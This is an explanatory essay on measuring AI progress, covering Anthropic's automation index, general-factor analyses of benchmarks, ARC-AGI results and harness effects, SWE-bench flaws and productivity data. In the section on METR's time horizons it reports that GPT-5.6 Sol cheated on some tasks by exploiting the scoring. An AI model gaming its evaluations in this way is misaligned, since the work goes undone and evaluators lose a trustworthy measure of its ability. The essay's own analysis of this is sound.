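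Anthropic has tried to measure AI's part in research more directly with its R&D Automation Index, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (fully autonomous work). Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

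IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic produced these figures. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Anthropic therefore supplied both the data and the graders for an index of its own progress. The rise from under 1% to 26% is too large to be a small grading error, but an independent evaluator might draw the line between collaborating and leading in a different place.

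The index also records who does the work, which is different from how fast it gets done. As a rough estimate from Brooks's formula, Anthropic would work 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast if Claude completed its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before. Claude speeds up other work too, so the real figure could be higher. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that staff now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude produces it, so some of the time saved in writing code may be lost waiting for review.

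Other evidence about speed comes mostly from asking people. Technical workers told METR in 2026 that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, much less than Anthropic's engineers had said. Such answers can be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI slowed down experienced programmers in a 2025 experiment. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had little evidence for its conclusion that its Opus 4.6 model could not easily replace junior researchers. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model already did too well on most of the company's formal tests for them to be informative.

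Results on tests of research ability are mixed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had essentially mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. Anthropic also compared models' decisions about what to do next in a project with those of its own researchers. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and one from April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

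Reproducing a result or choosing a next step is still easier than running a whole project. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, describes four attempts at autonomous research. It reports weaknesses both in carrying out the work and in judging which ideas were worth pursuing. Four attempts is a small sample, and models change every few months, but the findings fit Karpathy's rule about verification.

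If AI is better at some tasks than others, progress could spurt and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system whose total compute is the sum of two parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part uses 50 units and AI makes one ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 to 55. Another tenfold gain in that part only reduces the total to 50.5. The Gemini component that AlphaEvolve sped up was likewise a part that AI could improve, and a small one.

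The speed-up could also be confined to work that can be tested quickly, such as programming, mathematics and some AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a speed-up in everything. They add that the first could lead to the second, because a narrow AI system doing research to raise a benchmark score might find a method that learns from far fewer examples. That method would supply something like the ability Chollet considers missing, even though the system that found it lacked that ability.

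## Whether scores on many narrow tests reveal one general ability

Deep Blue and AlphaGo each beat one of the world's best players at a difficult game, but neither could take any other test. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, could not accept a chess position or text as input. Nobody could test whether a stronger Go program was also better at arithmetic, so each victory was good evidence of skill at one game but not of general ability. AlphaZero later used one learning method for Go, chess and shogi, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each.

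A language model can attempt any test that someone can write down, even if it scores badly, which the game programs could not do. Researchers can therefore give many models the same tests and check whether those that do well on one tend to do well on the rest. Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence makes this worth checking. If developers had developed skill at each test separately, one might expect the scores to be largely unrelated.

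### Extracting a general factor

Psychologists have looked for a general ability in people's test scores since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who did well on one mental test usually did well on others, even quite different ones. He attributed this to a single general intelligence, which he called g. Researchers now look in language models' scores for a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation across many tests.

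They start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescale every column so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. Then they calculate the correlation between each pair of tests, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall in perfect step, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises. Finally, a computer finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with the overall size of the weights held fixed. This sum is the first principal component, and researchers usually report its share of all the variation in the table. If K tests all have the same positive correlation r with one another, the calculation comes down to

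share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 among 12 tests on a public leaderboard, and a first component that accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. That share would be 1/12, or 8%, if the tests were unrelated, and 81% if every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.79. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40% to 60% as the usual range for people.

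Factor analysis, a closely related method, allows for the quirks of individual tests, such as confusing wording or wrong answer keys. It treats each score as

score = loading × general factor + a part specific to that test

A test's loading measures how strongly it depends on the factor. If nothing else connects two tests, their correlation is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. Studies that use this method often report the factor's share of the tests' common variation rather than of their total variation, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those for a first component.

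### A strong pattern with an uncertain number of parts

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published an early large study of language models in 2024. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns's 2025 master's thesis at Oxford, they began with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed redundant ones until 591 were left. Scores on 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. Ilić and Gignac had tried to sort the tests into abilities that psychologists recognise in people, such as reasoning about new problems and knowledge of mathematics, but no statistical model of this kind fitted acceptably. They settled on the general factor and a second factor for reading, writing and subject knowledge.

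Ilić and Gignac interpreted the general factor cautiously. According to Krakauer, they compared it to achievement, which in people comes largely from learning, and found little evidence of the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

Later studies found a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten tests. It seems well established that models good at one test tend to be good at others.

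Researchers agree less about how many further factors there are. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks, which they gave labels such as long-document comprehension and social and ethical judgment. Zhu found only one. The counts differ partly because the studies used different rules. Maimon and colleagues relied partly on a rule that keeps every factor that accounts for more of the variation in scores than one average test. Random scores for 60 models on 44 tests would also produce many factors of that size, so the rule tends to keep too many. Zhu used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than nearly all those that random scores produce. This can miss a real but minor ability, especially in a small sample. Maimon and colleagues also used a much wider range of tasks, so they may have found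 abilities that Zhu's tests didn't cover. Maimon and colleagues don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

### Models that all improve together

Some of the correlation could arise because newer models are better at everything. Suppose four successive models take two tests, A and B:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on A | 32 | 48 | 72 | 88 |
| Score on B | 28 | 52 | 68 | 92 |
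| A, compared with its trend | +0.8 | −2.4 | +2.4 | −0.8 |
| B, compared with its trend | −0.8 | +2.4 | −2.4 | +0.8 |

The 0.99 correlation between the scores is weaker evidence of a common ability than it looks, because both scores climb almost steadily, A by about 19.2 points per model and B by about 20.8. The last two rows show the scores after subtracting these straight-line trends. Whenever a model is above the trend on A, it is below the trend on B by the same amount, so the correlation between the remainders is −1.

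These numbers are invented to make the reversal as stark as possible. In real scores, much of the pattern remains after adjusting for time. Krakauer removed a straight-line time trend from the scores of 19 models on five tests. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on the leading factor. Adjusting every test for date lowered that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%. The estimated drop is imprecise, with a 95% range from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5.

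The adjusted figure can understate the general factor, because removing the effect of the date also removes real progress. Newer models do better because their developers have better data, better methods and more computing power. If these raise many abilities at once, the trend line captures that general improvement. In the example, model 4 beats model 1 by 56 points on A and 64 on B, but after the adjustment it is 1.6 points worse on A and 1.6 better on B.

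The same problem arises with pupils aged six to sixteen, whose reading and arithmetic scores correlate partly because older pupils are better at both. A teacher comparing two ten-year-olds should allow for age, but a researcher measuring what ten years of school achieve should not. Likewise, Zhu recommends that a buyer compare models released at about the same time, but a forecaster needs to keep the trend across release dates.

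### Whether the factor is just model size

Kearns suspects a different common cause, model size. He studied 4,395 openly available models on 19 groups of puzzles, which ranged from detecting sarcasm to evaluating logical formulas. The leading factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. If Kearns is right that this factor stands in for the number of weights in each model, the apparent general ability is mostly an indirect measure of size.

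Kearns's evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Size accounts for only 47% of the differences between models on this factor, and for at most 52% of the variation on any single group of puzzles. If two groups had only size in common, their correlation could be at most about 0.52, but the average was 0.64. After Kearns removed the effect of size, the average was still 0.48.

His strongest argument is that the dominant factor disappears in a better analysis. When he included size as an influence on ability and allowed scores to level off near the top and bottom of the scale, three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. When he kept the levelling off but left size out, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore seems to have disappeared because of the levelling off, with size contributing little.

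### Whether reasoning models weakened the factor

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell as developers began to specialise. To show this, Krakauer grouped the models by release date and repeated the analysis for each period, using four tests covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
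| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with the first models trained to reason step by step. If this training had split one broad ability into several, it would have changed the kind of ability these systems have, even though their scores kept rising on much the same index.

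Four models are far too few to show this, as Krakauer accepts. Even with seven models, when Krakauer shuffled the scores to remove any real connection between tests, the first component still explained 64% or more of the variance about one time in 20. This would happen more often with four models. When Krakauer added the models one by one to a growing group, the first component's share stayed above 90% throughout.

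The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is better supported, but it may simply reflect a narrower range of ability among the models tested. Suppose each test score is a model's ability plus some random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 3, the correlation between any two tests is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9, and the formula for four tests gives a share of 92.5%. If the abilities have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 and the share is 62.5%, even though every test still depends on the same single ability. Krakauer's peak period covers 13 months and includes models as far apart as Llama 2 and GPT-4, while the next period covers only about six months. Models had also begun to approach full marks on some of the tests, which narrows the spread of their scores.

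Krakauer also reports trade-offs between tests once the general factor is removed, but removing it produces negative correlations by itself. After Krakauer subtracted the first component from the five-test scores, 7 of the 10 correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. When the five tests have nearly equal weights, what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero, so a model that is above average on one test must be below average on others. The average correlation must then be about −0.25, almost exactly what Krakauer found. When Krakauer removed the time trend instead, all 10 correlations stayed positive.

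The scores may also reflect narrower abilities. Scores on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions were still clearly linked after the subtraction, as were scores on school arithmetic and programming.

### Two ways of looking for a second ability

Zhu investigated whether tests that imitate paid work, including professional tasks, command-line jobs and customer service for a bank, measure anything that a general score does not. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and pass marks before starting. The data came from a leaderboard by the company Artificial Analysis, which on 6 July 2026 listed 548 configurations, each a model at a particular setting. Of these, 421 had enough scores to qualify, but the main results come from the 96 with scores on all 12 tests, four of which imitate paid work.

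In the structural test, the four work tests did not form a factor of their own. The second-largest dimension in the scores accounted for 0.91 times as much variance as an average test, well below the 1.57 that random scores can produce.

The predictive test hid one work test at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other 11. If scores on the hidden test have a standard deviation of 10 points, Zhu's results correspond to these typical errors:

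| Information used | Typical error |
|---|---|
| None, so always guess the average | 10 points |
| Release date and model size | 7.4 points |
| The average of the other 11 tests | 4.7 points |
| Three factors from the other 11 tests | 4.3 points |

Three factors predicted better than one average, so the scores seem to reflect more than a single ability. The two results are compatible because a minor ability can be too weak to distinguish from chance in a table of 96 rows and still improve predictions slightly.

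The improvement is fragile, because it held for the simple linear methods that predicted best but reversed for methods based on decision trees. The three factors also improved predictions of most of the other eight tests, so the extra information was not specific to paid work. Because the other three work tests were always among the 11, the experiment can't show how well academic tests alone would predict work. Zhu says that hiding all four work tests at once would be a sharper test, but did not try it.

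The larger gap in the table is between the second and third rows. A model's average on other tests predicts its score on a new one much better than its age and size do. This is the main use of a general factor, and it helps justify summaries such as Epoch's index. Forecasters can reasonably expect a model that rises on such an index to improve on similar tests it hasn't yet taken.

### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

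A high score on a set of mathematics problems is direct evidence that a model can solve those problems, but only indirect evidence of "mathematical reasoning", which nobody can observe. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures.

Kearns describes two kinds of evidence that tests measure the same ability. Scores on different mathematics tests, for example, should correlate with one another, and they should correlate less with scores on a history test. The second condition is hard to meet when nearly all scores correlate. Some of Kearns's puzzles met it. Questions about penguins in a table and about coloured objects, which both involve looking up details in a list, had a correlation of 0.93, while sports questions and puzzles about liars had a correlation of only 0.11. But Zhu's work tests correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly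 as with one another, so it is difficult to argue that they measure a separate ability to do paid work.

Many benchmark makers offer no evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that a test measures what it is meant to measure. Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and, as Zhu reports, found that 53.4% came with any such evidence, which leaves roughly 207 with none. Only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models, so readers often could not tell whether a small lead was due to chance.

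Evidence from outside the tests would be more valuable. Researchers take g seriously in people partly because it predicts job performance, education and health. But the language model studies described here mostly compare benchmarks with each other. Zhu leaves open whether good scores on the work tests predict good results in actual jobs.

### One factor, many possible causes

Spearman thought g was a real mental capacity. Others accept the statistical pattern but reject the idea that it has a single cause, and Krakauer applies the same distinction to AI. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson offered an explanation that needs no general ability. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills and each test draws on 80 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will share about 64 skills, so their correlation will be about 64/80 = 0.8, close to the average in Zhu's data. A statistician would find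 a strong general factor, although no single skill matters more than any other.

Training for each test separately could produce the same pattern. A company with a large budget can collect training data for every popular test, and its model will then beat a poorer company's model on all of them. The correlations are therefore weak evidence against Chollet's view that high scores reflect skill bought with training data. Changing one part of a model's training and seeing which other abilities improve would be more informative. Greenblatt's example, that training on public code makes language models better at many other things, is evidence of this kind.

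A general factor also describes differences between models and does not measure how good they are. If every model gained 20 points on one test, the factor would stay the same. If every model got full marks on every test, there would be no differences to analyse and therefore no factor, even though the models would be more capable than before.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would therefore measure generality directly, as performance across a wide range of tasks of varying difficulty, without assuming an underlying intelligence. This is closer to what most forecasters mean by a general system. Dhar and colleagues also argue that testing on n tasks instead of one tightens a standard guarantee about future performance by a factor of roughly √n. But that guarantee covers only new tasks from the same pool, and someone has to choose the pool. A system that can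 do all office work but no manual work could get almost any score, depending on the mix of tasks.

Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use with people and gave them to ten models from 2025. The models' combined scores correlated at 0.86 with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks, so the general pattern extended to the new tests as a group. But scores on one part, a picture version of Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes, correlated at only 0.09 with those averages. With ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the low figure may be due to chance.

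It has a plausible explanation, however. People averaged 81% on the picture puzzles and about 44% on a version written in symbols, while the models generally did better with text than with pictures. On a separate task, searching for tokens hidden in boxes, Haznitrama and colleagues found that GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when they added a written description to the picture. The description contained no new information, so GPT-5's difficulty was largely in using what the picture showed. Most standard benchmarks are written tests, so a model's average on them may be a poor guide to its performance on a task that depends on vision.

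## Whether systems cope with tasks unlike those they were built for

A model that does well on eleven written tests will probably do well on a twelfth of the same sort, but its developers may have trained it for all twelve. Testing how it handles something new requires tasks that nobody could have prepared it for. In 2019, François Chollet published a definition of intelligence along with a set of coloured-grid puzzles, the first in a series of benchmarks made for this purpose. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the series.

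### Three versions of one idea

Each puzzle in the original version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and a new grid that the solver must change in the same way. In one puzzle, green lines run across a black background, and the solver has to fill every area enclosed by the lines with yellow. Knowing facts about the world doesn't help, and each puzzle has its own rule, so Chollet hoped solvers couldn't rely on stored knowledge or practice.

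Brute force could solve some of the original ARC puzzles. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of simple grid operations. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the grids but made the rules harder to find this way. For example, a puzzle might show shapes with holes in them and a key that matches each number of holes to a colour. The solver must recognise the key, count the holes in each shape and recolour the shape to match. With that many steps, there are far too many possible programs for a blind search.

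ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, some controls lengthen or shorten coloured mechanisms and others rotate them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had announced this as the first major format change since 2019 and listed exploration, planning and memory among the abilities the games would require.

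The scoring rule also penalises brute force. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, each completed level earns

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1, and later levels count for more. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking costs nothing, since only moves that change the game count as actions.

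At launch, the baseline for each game was the second-best result among ten first-time players. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that people have solved every game, not that a typical person would score 100%. Someone who finished every level using 1.5 times the baseline number of actions would score 44%.

### From below 1% to nearly 100%

In May 2025 the best published score on ARC-AGI-2 was 3.0%. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% that November. ARC-AGI-1 is no longer much use for comparing the leading models, because models from several companies all score 98.5%.

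Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The best score at launch was 0.37%, although a revised calculation in April raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 0.50%. The table separates results by harness, the software that manages a model's memory and tools during a test.

| Model | Date | ARC Prize's Standard harness | Harness with the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37% | – |
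| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The commentator Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called the 7.8% score both scandalously bad and scandalously good. It was far below what people manage, but about 18 times the 0.43% scored by GPT-5.5, released three months earlier. He noted that if the trend simply continued, models would master the benchmark by the end of the year. On the more generous harness, they did so by September.

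By 17 November, ARC Prize listed six results above 96%, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with GPT-6.2 at 100.00%. The list doesn't give the harness for each score and seems to mix results from different harnesses. GPT-5.6's 7.78% matches its Standard result, while GPT-6's 99.95% is close to Astra's result with OpenAI's memory features. So the newer scores don't show whether any model has improved on Astra's 62.7% under Standard conditions.

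The squared formula could exaggerate the pace of improvement. A model that halved its actions twice, from four times the baseline to twice the baseline and then to the baseline itself, would raise its score from 6% to 25% to 100%. But this probably explains only a small part of the rise in scores. ARC Prize found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game, so most of the rise must have come from games that earlier models could not work out at all.

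Models with similar scores on ARC-AGI-2 can score very differently on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3. Different harnesses may account for some of the gap. Even so, finding a rule in a few finished examples seems to be a different skill from choosing what to try next, and a general factor extracted from written tests could easily fail to capture the difference.

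### What the two harnesses show

Under the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and uses compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long session. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

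| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises this comparison and corrects TNW's earlier coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% even though the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, which is still a very large gain.

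TNW's title overstates the case, though. The weights were the same on both harnesses, and the adapter contains no information about the games. A harness can supply the ability itself. In tests with Duke University described by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 used a handmade harness and scored 97.1% on a game its builders knew, but 0% on one they didn't. Those builders had solved the familiar game themselves, whereas Astra's adapter only preserved work that the model had already done.

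Chollet makes much the same distinction. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rejects harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. He was responding to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes a game where no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with retained reasoning and compaction. The title refers to a tripling, but the score of 38.3% is nearly five times the official 7.8%, so OpenAI may have used a different baseline.

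The adapter offers a fairer comparison with people in one respect, because human testers had no notepad but didn't forget their own reasoning after every move. The Standard result still exposes a weakness, since a model that chose well what to write down should lose less when it can keep only its notes. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, and it now reports both results.

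### Practice on similar puzzles

ARC Prize keeps most of its games hidden, so a developer can't train a model on their answers. But the format has been public since a preview in summer 2025, and a company can make or buy thousands of similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) acknowledges that training data expanded to target earlier versions of the benchmark. In late 2025, for example, ARC Prize noticed that a Gemini 3 model matched the digits in its puzzles to the right colours, although the prompt contained only the digits.

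The best evidence about ARC-AGI-3 itself comes from Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. Opus 5 scored 30.2%, which ARC Prize attributed to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares that score with results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with two other models, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3.

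On one of Ning's puzzles, which used common game mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. On another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on games of this type, but his test can't identify what data Anthropic used, and Anthropic hasn't explained the gain. Two puzzles are very little evidence, and no comparable results are available here for Astra.

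Practice of this kind affects how the efficiency figures should be interpreted. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median is an easier standard than the second-best player of ten, but a reasonable one for ordinary people.

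Chollet's formula also includes prior knowledge, but action counts measure only experience during the game. They leave out everything Astra learned beforehand, including from any similar games, and the years of experience that people bring, some of it from video games. Astra may need fewer moves than a person to learn one of these games and still be a much less efficient learner by the full definition.

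### How much the result says about generality

Someone impressed by these results can cite Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, which reported when the benchmark came out that Chollet would regard any rapid improvement as real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize had also wrongly expected people to keep their lead in action efficiency even after AI could solve the games. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called Astra "a meaningful step change" in a comment that OpenAI published with the model. OpenAI had reason to choose a favourable comment, but ARC Prize used nearly the same words in its own analysis.

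Astra's way of playing is also evidence. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next. In a separate test, researchers let it write and run code. For the maze game, it first wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Human players didn't have such tools, so ARC Prize treats the result as the performance of the model and its tools together.

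This is close to the combination of networks and exact programs that Chollet had recommended, and is a small example of software writing the programs it needs while it learns a task. However, Astra's weights didn't change, so it would start any later game with the same ones.

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that the ability extends far. Three companies approached full marks within months of one another, as one might expect if all three had trained on the same public format. The games also have rules that never change, moves that always have the same effect, and definite goals. ARC Prize gives these as reasons for not calling Astra AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It had said at launch that full marks would not prove AGI, so it has not raised its standard in response to the scores.

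Cost is another reason for caution. Astra's best run cost $18,817, which is more than $139 per game, since the hidden set it played has fewer than the full 135 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $18 for each game they completed.

The two readings differ most over what should happen when the same models meet a task outside this family of games. A test published on 25 November 2026 offers some evidence. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the company Artificial Analysis had nine language models write code to control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial jobs. Each model got five practice runs per job and could save instructions for itself. It was then tested in rooms with different layouts and lighting.

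GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100 and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. It did well at a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor belt, and all nine models earned full marks for navigating a warehouse. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. The main difficulty was picking things up. When models managed to put a box on a shelf, they pressed it between the robot's palms and never closed the fingers.

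The robot results give both sides some support. The models coped with changed rooms and worked around their poor grip, which shows some adaptation. Yet laundry is routine for people, and five practice runs weren't enough for the models. GPT-6 Astra, which had also earned nearly full marks on the ARC-AGI-3 games, scored only 46.1 on the robot test, so systems that do well on the games can still perform very differently on other tasks. The sceptic seems right about how far the game results extend, but it also seems true, as the impressed reader holds, that these systems can now work out the rules of a small unfamiliar world.

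### Scores that measure something else

ARC Prize at least knows what its games reward. On many tests of practical work, a high or low score may reflect something other than a model's ability. SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems from SWE-bench, was long the standard test of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its problems that models often failed. The audit found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

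Those errors affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who solved everything correctly might score as low as 84%. A model that had memorized the published solutions could score higher, because it could reproduce the answer that each faulty test accepts. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect better memorization rather than better programming. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure.

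Cheating can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated, for instance by exploiting the scoring.

The range is so wide because success usually falls slowly as tasks get longer. Going from 11 hours to 270 takes about 4.6 doublings. If a model's success rate dropped by five percentage points with each doubling, counting another 23 attempts in every 100 as successes would move the horizon from 11 hours to 270. METR also considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the upper estimate has little meaning as a number of hours.

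Someone deciding whether to give the model a job should count cheating as failure, since the work didn't get done. But a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure may understate its ability. A forecaster can't learn from either figure how long a task the model could complete if it never cheated.

### From a test to finished work

Even a valid test score measures only part of a job. In a study that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

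Brooks's arithmetic shows how the first two figures could fit together. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, about 64% of the time spent on it disappears. A 30% rise in output means that about 23% of all the work has disappeared. So

coding's share of the work = 0.23 / 0.64 = 36%

If writing code were a little over a third of the work behind a release, and the rest took as long as before, a 180% gain in coding would give about 30% more releases. This is only an illustration, because the 180% measures activity, which isn't the same as speed, and it is the top of the study's range.

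The remaining work includes deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it with users and getting approval to release it. The organisation causes only some of the delay in this work, for example by keeping a release schedule set when programmers worked more slowly. Anthropic's staff fall behind on review partly because they have to catch Claude's mistakes, so a more reliable model would shorten the queue without any change to the company's procedures.

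Sometimes the software connecting a model to a task limits its performance. Laurente-Ticong also describes a Robocurve experiment in which Astra used real robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in five of ten attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. Researchers then gave it tools for adjusting the arms' speed and sending several commands at once. It succeeded in all ten attempts, in a median of four minutes, and the average computing cost per attempt fell from $164.34 to $12.72. The model was the same throughout, so anyone who had seen only the original trial would have underestimated it. Better control software might also enable the simulated robot to grasp laundry, though nobody has shown this yet.

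Downloads depend even less on the model's skill at writing code. People have limited time to try new software, so a firm that releases 30% more programs doesn't automatically gain 30% more users. The extra releases might also have been less useful than the old ones, and the shortfall would then partly reflect poor choices about what to build. Brooks thought those choices were the hardest part of the work, and neither ARC-AGI-3 nor SWE-bench Verified requires a model to make them.
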